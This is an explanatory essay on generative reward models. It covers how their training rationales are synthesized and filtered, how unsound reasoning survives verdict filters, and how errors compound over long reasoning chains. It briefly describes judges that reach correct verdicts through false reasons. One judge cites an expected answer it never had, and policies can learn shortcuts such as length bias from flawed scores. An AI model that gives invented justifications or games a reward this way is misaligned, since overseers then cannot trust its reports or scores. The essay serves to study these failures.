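# Compounding errors in the synthesized reasoning of generative reward models, and why self-improvement cannot verify it

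## What a generative reward model is and where its reasoning comes from

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a question and a proposed answer, writes out its reasoning about the answer, and ends with a verdict on whether the answer is correct. When it compares two answers, the verdict is which one is better. Developers use the verdict as a reward, either to train another language model or to choose among that model's outputs. An older and still common kind of reward model outputs only a number.

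A generative reward model learns to write such assessments largely from examples. People seldom write these examples because the work is slow and expensive. Usually a language model writes them, and developers keep the ones that reach the correct verdict. Bad reasoning can also lead to a correct verdict, so some of it remains in the examples. A model trained on them then grades the work of other models, or its own.

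### What a reward model does for a policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. A candidate is an answer that the policy has written but that has not yet been assessed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two uses for a reward model.

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N candidates for the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring candidate. The policy doesn't change, so any gain depends on whether better answers get higher scores.

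Reinforcement learning changes the policy. Here too the policy writes a candidate and the reward model scores it, but an optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights in the light of the score. For a prompt $x$ and a candidate $y$ the adjustment has the form

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy writes $y$ in reply to $x$, and $\Psi$ for how good $y$ was, often in comparison with the policy's average candidate. The gradient term gives the direction in which to move the weights so that $y$ becomes more likely. A positive $\Psi$ moves them that way and a negative $\Psi$ moves them back. Training repeats this over many batches of prompts, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of its earlier self.

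Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both use only the reward model's score or its choice between two candidates. If a bad answer scores too high in best-of-N sampling, the damage is limited to one user getting one bad answer. In reinforcement learning, the same score makes the policy more likely to write similar answers.

### A score alone and a score with reasons

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One of their examples shows the difference well. Tim replaces a \$60-a-month cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs \$10. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost \$10 each, but he saves 20 percent by bundling them. How much does he save?

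The candidate solution calculates the bundle price as 80 percent of \$10, or \$8, then adds Netflix to get \$18 and a saving of \$42. This calculation overlooks the word "each". The two bundled services cost \$20 before the discount and \$16 after it, so Tim pays \$26 including Netflix and saves \$34.

Zhang and colleagues' score-only model gave this candidate 0.999. A score-only model is a classifier that reads the problem and the candidate, then converts a single internal value from the network into an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the candidate is correct. It produces no text, so an engineer who doubts the score has no written reasoning to inspect.

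The generative reward model, or judge for short, checked the candidate line by line. It accepted the first two steps and marked the third, the \$8 bundle, as incorrect. It then worked out the \$16, the \$26 and the \$34, and ended with "No". The text a judge writes before its verdict is called its rationale. The rationale is a chain of reasoning about the candidate, which is itself mostly a chain of reasoning about Tim's bills.

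To get a score out of this, Zhang and colleagues read off the probability that the judge attaches to the word "Yes" at the point where the verdict comes:

$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the candidate, $I_{\text{CoT}}$ the instruction to verify step by step, $v$ the rationale, and $I$ the closing question whether the answer is correct; $\theta$ now stands for the judge's weights. The second half of the line matters as much as the first. The judge samples $v$ at random from the many rationales it might write, so another run can produce another rationale and another score. To even this out, the judge writes $K$ rationales for the same candidate and averages:

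$$r_K(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v^{(i)}, I)$$

This is usually called majority voting, although the formula averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Zhang and colleagues set $K$ to 32 unless they state otherwise. The averaged score for the cable problem was 0.0015, so the 32 probabilities add up to 0.048. Each must therefore be below 5 percent, which means that none of the rationales led to a confident "Yes". The judge was less consistent on a harder problem about the equation of a line. The one rationale that Zhang and colleagues print identifies the candidate's mistake, but the average over all the rationales was 0.438.

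On GSM8K, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as the policy and 16 candidates per problem, selection by a trained 9-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasons raised the share of problems solved from 73 to 93.4 percent. Any decent selection method would produce most of that gain, and the judge's margin over a score-only model can be much smaller. On college mathematics, which neither model had trained on, the results were 56.1 percent with the judge and 53.0 percent with the score-only model. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately, without a rationale. It did about as well as the score-only model or slightly better, which suggests that the improvement comes more from the written reasoning than from replacing a number with a word.

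Outside mathematics, the evidence is mixed. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that generative reward models perform more robustly on unfamiliar data, while Lambert writes that they tend to trail the older kind on standard reward model tests. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that give only a verdict, in creative writing. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the reference labels at every size tested. Yet when both kinds were used to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. However, the two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, and the model that rated the policies was itself a verdict-only judge. A smaller follow-up with a different rater was inconclusive.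 Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge that gets better test scores by reasoning will also train better policies.

### Three places where an error can sit

In the cable problem, the only error is in the candidate. The rationale is sound and the verdict is right. Errors can also occur in the rationale or the verdict, and an error in one of the three does not always mean there is an error in the others.

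The judge could have objected to the wrong line and still reached the right verdict. For example, it might have accepted the \$8 bundle, claimed that Netflix costs \$12, and ended with "No". The score could be just as low, because the formula uses only the probability of "Yes", not whether the objection holds. Or the judge might have overlooked "each", as the candidate did, and ended with "Yes". The rationale, verdict, and score would then all be wrong, even though the rationale would read like a careful confirmation.

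Some of the examples that Zhang and colleagues chose to illustrate their method pair a correct verdict with faulty reasoning. In one problem, John was twice as old as Jim when Digimon came out 20 years ago, John is 28 now, and the question is Jim's age. The candidate solution sets up an equation that treats John's age 20 years ago as 28, and gets 44 for Jim. The judge accepted the equation and the algebra that follows from it, and marked only the last line as an error. Its verdict, "No", was correct because Jim is 24, but anyone who used the rationale to fix the solution would have changed the wrong line. In another example, the candidate simplifies the square root of 53 to 9. The judge correctly rejected this, but on the ground that the square root of 53 is a prime number. In fact, 53 is prime and its square root is not a whole number. In a third example, about ice cream on a buy-two-get-one-free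 offer, the judge correctly rejected the candidate's answer of 3, but its rationale counted four paid scoops and two free ones, put the total at six, and then gave the answer as 4.

A judge that picked between two verdicts at random would be right half the time. A correct answer to a word problem is much harder to reach by luck, so it is better evidence of sound reasoning. Even then, Zhang and colleagues note that a candidate solution can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

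Judges that compare two candidates have the same weakness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge declared both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical inaccuracies. The judge's choice matched the human label even though its rationale relied on a false statement. Wang and colleagues found that such cases are common even among leading commercial models.

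The usual method of training judges by reinforcement learning does not correct this, because it rewards agreement between the verdict and the label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that an unreliable critique earns the full reward if it happens to end in the right choice, which makes the judge more likely to write others like it.

### Why language models write the rationales

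People could write the rationales, but the number needed makes this impractical. Zhang and colleagues used about 7,200 training problems and kept up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect candidates for each, or as many as 230,000 candidates in total. Each candidate needs at least one rationale, and the judge improved when it had several. At three minutes per rationale, a teacher would need more than 11,000 hours to write one for each of 230,000 candidates, and these cover only grade-school arithmetic. Fewer people are qualified to write rationales for harder material, and Zhang and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as models surpass human reasoning.

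Preference data also contains few explanations, since the label records only which of two answers someone preferred. Li and colleagues designed their training set around this shortage, using 12,000 pairs of answers with a human critique and 48,000 with only the label.

So developers synthesize the rationales. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.0 Pro a correct solution for reference, had it write the rationales, and kept those whose verdict matched the known answer. Gemini 1.0 Pro had also written the candidate solutions being graded. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage because the method needs neither human writers nor a stronger model. The results partly support them, since small judges trained on these rationales outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro when it was only prompted to grade. This is probably because the known answers, used both to write and to filter the rationales,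 added information to the training data that the prompted model lacked.

That comparison also explains why the terminology is confusing. Lambert uses "LLM-as-a-judge" as a synonym for generative reward modeling, whereas *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reserves it for off-the-shelf models not trained for the task. Off-the-shelf and trained judges can write very similar text, but only the trained judge has learned from synthesized rationales, including any errors they contain.

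### The loop

Once a model can write candidates and a model can assess them, developers can use each one's output to train the other. Each round of this training has four steps.

1. Generate. The policy writes a number of candidates for each problem. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as typical of successful work. For the cable problem, some would end in 42 and some in 34.
2. Judge. The judge writes one or more rationales for each candidate and turns its verdicts into a score.
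3. Select. A simple rule keeps the candidates with the highest scores, for instance the best one for each problem.
4. Retrain. The policy trains on the selected candidates, as if they were model answers.

A single round is called rejection sampling. It becomes a self-improvement loop when the rounds repeat and the model trains on outputs that it, or a copy of it, both produced and selected. Reinforcement learning repeats the same process in smaller steps, making high-scoring candidates more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The judge can also train in rounds, on rationales that an earlier version wrote. The policy and judge can be the same network. Zhang and colleagues trained their judges to write correct solutions as well as assess them, and found that a moderate amount of training on solutions improved the assessments. They did not run a self-improvement loop, and left the use of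 such judges in reinforcement learning to later work.

If someone knows that Tim saves \$34, a one-line program can reject every candidate that ends in 42. But the loop is most attractive where nobody has the answer, as with new problems, long proofs, essays and advice, and there the judge's verdict replaces the answer key. If the judge overlooks "each", the candidate with 42 enters the training set with a high score, and the next policy learns to misread the problem the same way. If that policy or a copy of it becomes the next judge, it repeats the misreading in its verdicts. If the judge instead rejects 42 for a bad reason, the selection is correct, but the bad reason goes uncorrected and can produce a wrong verdict on another problem. The selection rule can't detect either error because it uses only scores. This leaves open whether the loop can detect flawed rationales.

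## Producing and filtering the training rationales

Flawed rationales usually enter a judge's training data when developers first assemble it, before any self-improvement loop begins. Every procedure for producing rationales starts from labeled candidates, whose correct verdicts are already known. The procedures differ in who writes the rationale, how much information the writer has in advance, and what developers do with rationales that end in the wrong verdict.

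### Sampling and the verdict filter

Zelikman and colleagues published the oldest of these procedures, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. They designed it for models that solve problems, not for judges. STaR needs questions with known answers but doesn't need worked solutions. The model writes a chain of reasoning and an answer for each question, developers discard the chains that end in a wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest. The process then repeats with the retrained model.

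Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, applied STaR to judges that choose between two candidates. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict, and the rationale stays in the training set only if the verdict matches the label. This rule is the verdict filter. Training then minimizes

$$-\log \pi(r \mid x, y_1, y_2) \;-\; \log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2, r)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the candidates, $r$ is the rationale and $I$ the verdict. The left-hand term makes the judge more likely to write every sentence of $r$, including any false ones.

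The procedure is cheap because it needs labels but no human writer or second model. The judge also learns from text in its own style, written using only the information it will have in use. The procedure's weakness is that the filter checks only the verdict.

How much bad reasoning gets past the filter depends mainly on how easy it is to reach the right verdict by luck. Let $s$ be the share of sampled rationales that are sound, $a$ the probability that a sound rationale ends in the right verdict, and $g$ the same probability for an unsound one. The filter keeps a share $sa$ of all rationales that are sound and a share $(1-s)g$ that are not. The unsound share of the training set is therefore

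$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s\,a + (1-s)\,g}$$

If 60 of 100 rationales are sound, and sound ones reach the right verdict 95 percent of the time, then 57 sound rationales pass a filter that keeps only those with the right verdict. If the verdict is a choice between two options and the 40 unsound rationales are right half the time, 20 of them also pass, so 26 percent of the 77 rationales kept are unsound. If the problem instead has a numerical answer that unsound reasoning reaches only 5 percent of the time, 2 of the 40 pass, and unsound rationales make up 3 percent of those kept.

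The same result in terms of odds shows what the filter contributes:

$$\frac{\text{unsound}}{\text{sound}}\ \text{after filtering} \;=\; \frac{1-s}{s} \times \frac{g}{a}$$

The filter multiplies the odds of unsoundness by $g/a$, whatever they were before. Checking a numerical answer divides the odds by 19, but checking a two-way verdict only roughly halves them, so developers find a judge's reasoning harder to filter than a solver's. Sampling more rationales doesn't help, because the unsound share stays at 26 percent. The difference grows on harder material. If only 20 percent of the rationales are sound before filtering, 17 percent of a solver's filtered chains are unsound, compared with 68 percent of a judge's filtered rationales.

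Assuming that unsound rationales are right only half the time may be too favorable. If longer answers tend to be better, a rationale that favors an answer only for its length will be right more often than that. With $g$ at 0.7, the unsound share in the first example rises from 26 to 33 percent.

Zhang and colleagues report that, for the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, rationales sampled with a plain instruction to verify step by step were often still poor after filtering. They attribute this to guessing, which succeeds 50 percent of the time.

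The formula also assumes that the labels are right. In mathematics, the label usually comes from a program that compares the candidate's final answer with the known one. The program sometimes rejects a correct answer, and it accepts any solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. When a rationale correctly identifies the faulty step and ends in "No", it contradicts the label, so the filter discards it and keeps rationales that miss the error and end in "Yes". Zhang and colleagues therefore used a candidate's rationales only if more than half of them matched the program's label. This removes many mislabeled candidates, but it also removes correctly labeled candidates that the writer mostly gets wrong, which are probably the ones a judge could learn the most from.

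Mahan and colleagues measured what a judge gains from training on filtered rationales, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained it on two collections of labeled pairs: UltraFeedback, with 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They split each collection into three parts and used one part per round, with the latest version of the judge writing new rationales. They then tested the judges on held-out pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark with pairs on chat, reasoning and safety. The accuracies below come from a majority vote over 32 rationales.

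On UltraFeedback, the model agreed with 67.75 percent of the labels before training and 67.4 percent after three rounds of training on filtered rationales. On UltraInteract, the same procedure raised accuracy from 68.8 percent to 75.0, then 79.2, and finally 80.1 percent.

Mahan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the formula suggests a reason. If a judge reproduced the mix of sound and unsound rationales in its training set, one round would raise the accuracy in the two-way example from 77 to 83 percent. That gain depends on $a$ being well above $g$. In mathematics and code, one candidate is usually right and the other wrong, so sound reasoning leads to the label. For general requests, which answer is better can be a matter of taste, and UltraFeedback's labels are an AI model's judgments. Two sound rationales can then reach different verdicts, so $a$ falls toward $g$ and the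 filter removes rationales almost at random.

### Writing a rationale to fit the label

A judge learns nothing from plain sampling about the pairs it always gets wrong, because filtering removes all its rationales for them. STaR adds a step for such cases, called rationalization, in which developers tell the model the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Mahan and colleagues trained one version of their judge on rationales of this kind. They told the model writing the rationales which response was better and asked it to explain why.

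The procedure yields a rationale for every labeled pair, but it makes the verdict filter useless. Both sound and unsound rationales now support the given verdict, so $a$ and $g$ are both 1 and the unsound share of the training set is $1-s$. In the earlier example, all 40 unsound rationales would pass the filter.

Reasoning written to fit an answer may not lead to it. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, tested this with word problems and the wrong answers of simulated students. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a problem and a wrong answer, and asked it to write out the work of a seventh-grader who reaches that answer by making one plausible mistake. The model could also reply that no single mistake would produce the answer. They then hid the final answer and gave the rest of the reasoning to a smaller model, which they had trained to continue students' work without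 correcting it. The smaller model reached the intended answer for 42.9 percent of 26,584 pieces of reasoning.

The smaller model recovered the answer only 70.2 percent of the time on the dataset's original student work, so the fair baseline for the 42.9 percent result is 70.2 percent rather than 100. The gap is still large, at 27.3 percentage points.

One of their examples shows how such reasoning goes wrong. Julia bought a package of plastic spoons, her husband gave her 5 more, she used 3 to sample her stew, and she had 12 when she set the table. How many were in her package? The correct answer is 10, but the model had to explain an answer of 4. It set up the right equation and got 10. Then it wrote that, because Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package size was 10 − 6 = 4. Nothing in the problem justifies subtracting 6, except that doing so gives the required answer.

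This kind of flaw isn't always easy to spot. A second model, acting as an experienced teacher, gave the top mark for realism to 67.3 percent of the reasoning, far more than the share that reached the intended answer. It gave the lowest mark, reserved for forced or incoherent work, to 23.8 percent.

The labels used to train a judge are normally correct, whereas Claude had to defend wrong answers and probably tended toward the right ones. Rationales fitted to true labels may therefore be consistent more often. Ikram and colleagues didn't test judges, so their percentage doesn't apply to them. But a judge's rationale can fail in the same way, for example by listing more faults in one answer and then rating it higher to match the label.

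The label-fitted judge of Mahan and colleagues did well on familiar material but poorly on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50 percent. After three rounds, its accuracy was 73.2 percent on UltraFeedback and 90.8 percent on UltraInteract, both well above the results of the judge trained on filtered samples. Its RewardBench accuracy fell with every round, from 75.8 to 71.9 to 69.5 percent for the version trained on UltraFeedback, and from 68.6 to 61.4 to 58.2 percent for the version trained on UltraInteract.

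Mahan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the training text and the judge's own writing. The judge can imitate label-fitted rationales on familiar prompts, but on new ones it drifts into text unlike anything it trained on. Another possible explanation is that the judge learns to justify a verdict it has already chosen. A writer who knows the label can favor the winner from the first sentence, so a judge that imitates the writer has to pick a side before it has examined anything. The results on UltraInteract fit this second explanation. Replacing one rationale with a vote among 32 raised the label-fitted judge's accuracy only from 90.4 to 90.8 percent, which suggests that its rationales nearly always reached the same verdict. For a judge trained on preference pairs, a method described below, the same change raised accuracy from 85.6 to 90.2 percent.

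The judges' learning rates also differ. Mahan and colleagues list a rate for the label-fitted judge that is twenty times the rate for the judge trained on filtered samples. A higher rate changes the model more, which could account for part of the gain on familiar material and part of the loss on RewardBench. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rationales from that of the learning rate.

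### Showing the writer a reference solution

Developers can give the model that writes the rationales a worked solution instead of a verdict on the candidate solution. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, prompting the model to use a model-generated solution to find any wrong step in the candidate.

A reference solution reveals the verdict almost as reliably as a label does, because the writer can compare the two final answers. The filter is therefore weak here too, and any improvement has to come from better reasoning. In the running example, the share of sound rationales would have to rise from 60 to above 74 percent for this procedure to produce a cleaner training set than plain sampling with the filter.

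Giving the writer a reference evidently produced better training data. With a 7-billion-parameter judge choosing among the candidates, 87.8 percent of problems were solved without a reference and 91.7 percent with one, which reduced the share of unsolved problems by about a third.

A final answer on its own seems to help much less. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models to find the erroneous steps in solutions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. They compared each model's results on redundant steps, invalid steps and subtler faults such as missing conditions. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons and had a negligible effect in the other. GPT-5.4-nano did somewhat worse at finding redundant steps when given the answer. In a separate test of the models' own reasoning, the answer improved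 all four models' scores on one of four datasets, but had no consistent effect on at least two of the others.

These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who used a much older model and measured how well a judge performed after training. The difference most likely lies in the information the writer gets. From a final answer of \$34, the writer can tell that the cable solution is wrong, but a reference solution also includes the step where the bundle costs \$16, which the writer can compare with the faulty \$8.

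Zhang and colleagues also found that using four rationales per candidate instead of one added a few percentage points to both the judge's accuracy and the share of problems solved. They suspect that the errors in different rationales partly cancel out, so the judge is less likely to learn any particular one. This would work only for errors that vary from one rationale to the next, and not for an error the writer makes every time, such as misreading "each".

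The reference solution has a side effect that the accuracy figures don't show. Zhang and colleagues removed it from the prompt before training, so that the judge would work under the same conditions in training and in use, but the rationales still referred to it. In one printed example, a candidate solution correctly finds that a swimmer takes 54 minutes longer to swim three miles on a hot day than on a cold one. The trained judge marks each step as correct and reaches the right verdict, but one of its reasons is invented. It says that the expected answer is also 54 minutes, though it had no expected answer to consult.

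For two simpler tasks, sorting words and joining the last letters of words, Zhang and colleagues avoided such problems by having a program write the rationales. A 2-billion-parameter judge trained on these error-free rationales selected answers almost as well as a perfect checker would have. But a program that can write a flawless rationale can also check the answer, so this method is possible only for tasks that don't need a trained judge.

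### Borrowing a stronger model's rationales

A stronger model should produce a larger share of sound rationales before filtering. If 90 percent are sound instead of 60, the formula gives an unsound share of about 6 percent after filtering, even for a two-way verdict. On this reasoning, developers should always generate rationales with the strongest model they can afford.

The results of Mahan and colleagues don't support this. They repeated the filtered-sampling experiment on UltraFeedback with three different writers for the first-round rationales. In the second and third rounds, the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own. They used UltraFeedback's labels to filter the rationales in every round.

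| Writer in round 1 | UltraFeedback accuracy, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | RewardBench accuracy, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the judge itself | 68.6 / 67.7 / 67.4 | 77.3 / 77.6 / 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5 / 70.1 / 69.6 | 77.1 / 68.8 / 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9 / 68.6 / 71.7 | 69.6 / 75.6 / 78.3 |

GPT-4 was the strongest model used to write rationales, but training on them initially made the judge less accurate than it was with no training. A judge trained only on GPT-4's rationales did no better, scoring 62.6 percent on UltraFeedback. Accuracy recovered once the judge went back to writing its own rationales. Mahan and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the model being trained wrote the training text.

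*Shape of Thought* (2025) compares training problem-solving models on human solutions, on model-written solutions with right answers, and on model-written solutions with wrong answers. It argues that the distribution of the text matters more than its correctness. If the same holds for judges, counting unsound rationales isn't enough to predict how good a training set will be.

But a mismatch in style can't be the whole explanation. The judge that began with rationales from the 70-billion-parameter model started well, then lost almost 14 points on RewardBench over rounds in which it trained only on its own writing. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback fell by less than one point over the same rounds, so a developer who tested it only on held-out pairs from the training collection would have noticed almost nothing. Mahan and colleagues describe this only as "somewhat worse generalization" and offer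 no cause. They appear to have trained each judge once, so another run might look different. Even so, this judge got worse although the labels kept the verdicts in its training data correct throughout.

### Learning from the discarded rationales

The verdict filter throws away every rationale with a wrong verdict. Mahan and colleagues also tried putting these to use. For the same two candidates they paired a rationale that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict, and trained the judge by direct preference optimization. This method maximizes

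$$\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(I_w, r_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(I_w, r_w)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(I_l, r_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(I_l, r_l)} \right)$$

where $r_w$ and $I_w$ are the rationale and verdict that came out right, $r_l$ and $I_l$ are those that came out wrong, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the judge. All the probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the two candidates. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it responds. The judge improves on this measure by making the successful rationale more likely relative to the unsuccessful one.

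Training on pairs worked much better than training on filtered samples alone. On UltraFeedback, the judge's accuracy was 73.9 percent with pairs and 67.4 percent with filtered samples alone. The higher figure matched score-only reward models trained on the same data. On UltraInteract, the judge trained on pairs reached 90.2 percent, slightly below the score-only models' roughly 94 percent. Unlike the label-fitted judge, it also did well on unfamiliar material, scoring about 82 percent on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback. After training on UltraInteract, its score on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 87.2 percent, up from 76.6 for the untrained model, but its score on the other categories fell from 78.0 to 75.0 percent.

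The two-way example helps explain why pairs work better. The filter keeps 77 of 100 rationales, of which 74 percent are sound, and discards 23, of which only 13 percent are sound. If developers drew one rationale at random from each group, the kept one would be sound and the discarded one unsound in 64 percent of pairs. The reverse would be true in 3 percent. In the remaining third, both would be sound or both unsound, and the training would reward luck or some irrelevant difference. Real pairs concern the same two candidates, so they won't follow these percentages exactly. But a pair at least contains a contrast that tends to favor sound reasoning, whereas training a judge only on its own filtered rationales mostly reinforces text it was already likely to write.

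In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark." The other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained model picks the longer list, citing its detail. The judge trained on pairs criticizes the short answer for lacking depth but still picks it. Its rationale gives a reason relevant to the request, which is that the user asked for two species and the longer list names three.

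This is a single example chosen to illustrate a success. Mahan and colleagues measured whether verdicts matched labels, not whether rationales were sound, so we can't tell from the six-point gain how much the reasoning improved.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone

These experiments date from 2024. Developers have since moved toward training the judge with the reinforcement learning described earlier, which needs no stored rationales. The judge takes the policy's place and receives a reward for each verdict that matches the label.

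Three well-known judges from 2025 use this method but differ in the training that comes before it. The Reward Reasoning Model learns to assess answers through reinforcement learning, without example rationales to imitate. RM-R1 first learns from rationales written by stronger models. DeepSeek-GRM first trains on sampled rationales that passed a verdict filter, and it learns to write its own principles for judging a request before applying them.

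This method is attractive because developers need only labels, which they have in large numbers, and because the judge always learns from its own current writing. Like training on pairs, it uses both right and wrong verdicts. Li and colleagues' objection that a bad critique can earn the full reward still applies.

The reward can still favor sound reasoning, as the earlier example shows. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.77, and the update compares each reward with that average. Sound rationales earn 0.95 on average, which is 0.18 above it, and unsound ones earn 0.50, which is 0.27 below it. Over many samples, the judge should therefore shift toward sound rationales, even though 26 percent of the rationales it learns to repeat are unsound.

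This advantage is $a - g$, which is 0.45 for the two-way verdict and 0.90 for the numerical answer. It can shrink during training. If the judge learns a shortcut that predicts the label, such as preferring the longer answer, its unsound rationales reach the right verdict more often and $g$ rises. Once $g$ equals $a$, the reward no longer favors sound rationales over unsound ones, however accurate the verdicts are.

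## How an error spreads through one chain of reasoning, and what voting repairs

A flawed rationale may contain only one original mistake. In the cable problem, the candidate wrongly prices the bundle at \$8, then does correct arithmetic on that number. A judge's rationale can go wrong in the same way, and a longer one has more places where the first mistake can occur.

### A fixed chance of error at each step

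Suppose that each step has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, whatever happens at the other steps, and that any wrong step ruins the result. A chain of $n$ steps is then right with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

At 98 percent accuracy per step, 67 percent of 20-step chains are right, but only 13 percent of 100-step chains.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for the length $H$ at which a share $s$ of chains is still right:

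$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln (1-e)}$$

With an error rate of 2 percent per step, more than half of all chains have failed by step 35. Halving the rate to 1 percent roughly doubles that length, to 69 steps. The error rate can be far lower on easy steps. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and add them in a single reply, and recorded the longest sum that each model got right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers, which by the formula means about one error in 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 432, or about one error in 1,900 steps.

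Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, because real chains break its assumptions. It assumes, for one, that the model never corrects an error. If the model catches and repairs 80 percent of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 2 to 0.4 percent, and the share of correct 20-step chains rises from 67 to 92 percent. Some errors also leave the final answer unchanged, which raises that share too. For example, the judge that miscounted the ice cream scoops still rejected the wrong answer.

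Another assumption is that errors fall evenly along the chain. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro marked which segments of each solution introduced a fatal error, and people checked its marking. More than 85 percent of the failures began in the first 30 percent of the text, and 43.5 percent of the failed solutions had exactly one bad segment. The first figure probably overstates how early the errors come, because failed solutions were much longer than successful ones and most of the extra text came after the error, which makes its relative position earlier. The second figure fits the cable example, where one misreading is enough to make the answer wrong.

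The formula also treats errors as independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, and proposes an error rate that rises linearly with depth. The argument for a linear rise is indirect, since it draws on experiments with separately trained one-layer networks. But the choice matters when extrapolating to longer chains. If the error rate starts at about 1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, 66 percent of 20-step chains are right, almost the same as with a constant 2 percent, so we can't distinguish the two by testing short chains. At 100 steps, 0.2 percent of chains are right with the rising rate, compared with 13 percent with the constant rate.

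### Judging step by step or judging the whole answer

Some judges check every step of a candidate solution and accept it only if all the steps pass. The formula then applies to the judge's false alarms. A judge that wrongly objects to 2 percent of correct steps rejects 33 percent of flawless 20-step solutions and 87 percent of flawless 100-step solutions.

False alarms also bias the judge toward short answers. If it misses 30 percent of real errors, it accepts a five-step solution with one error 28 percent of the time, but a flawless 80-step solution only 20 percent of the time. In best-of-N sampling, the short wrong answer would often win, and in reinforcement learning, the policy would learn to write shorter solutions.

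A whole-answer judge may also go through the steps in its rationale, but it gives only one verdict, at the end. It can object to a step and still accept the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, both for judges that write rationales and for score-only models.

They explain their experimental results partly with a proof. In it, a step-by-step judge's score is the product of the probabilities it gives to each step, so on a logarithmic scale the errors at the steps add up. Let $\Delta$ be the total error for a solution of $T$ steps. Lee and colleagues assume that the error at each step has a variance of at least $\sigma^2$, and that errors at different steps cancel each other only to a limited degree, which they express by $\gamma$. From this they derive

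$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \;\ge\; (\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T$$

The expected squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to the solution's length. For a judge that samples a rationale, the bracket also includes sampling noise, so this lower bound rises faster. For whole-answer judges, Lee and colleagues derive an upper bound that doesn't contain $T$.

The result for step-by-step judges is stronger than the one for whole-answer judges. The growth for step-by-step judges follows from plausible assumptions about single steps. The bound for whole-answer judges doesn't contain $T$ because the theorem assumes that their noise doesn't depend on length, but they might well get worse on long solutions too. The proof also assumes that if the last step is correct, all earlier steps are too. Yet Lee and colleagues found that 15.3 percent of solutions in ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions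 with marked errors, had a wrong step and a right answer.

Lee and colleagues first tested the judges in mathematics, where people had labeled the training steps. The two judges that write rationales performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, with the whole-answer judge slightly ahead. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects including law and health, that whole-answer judge was the most reliable of the four designs, and the step-by-step judge that writes rationales was not competitive. The step-by-step judges also lost more accuracy than the others as solutions got longer.

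To see whether length explained the difference between subjects, Lee and colleagues correlated the average number of steps in each subject with each judge's gain over a simple majority vote among the candidates. The correlation was −0.61 for the step-by-step judge with rationales and +0.40 for the whole-answer judge with rationales. With 14 subjects, a correlation must be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be significant by the usual test, so only the −0.61 is significant. The correlation was −0.06 for the score-only step-by-step judge, although the theorem applies to it too.

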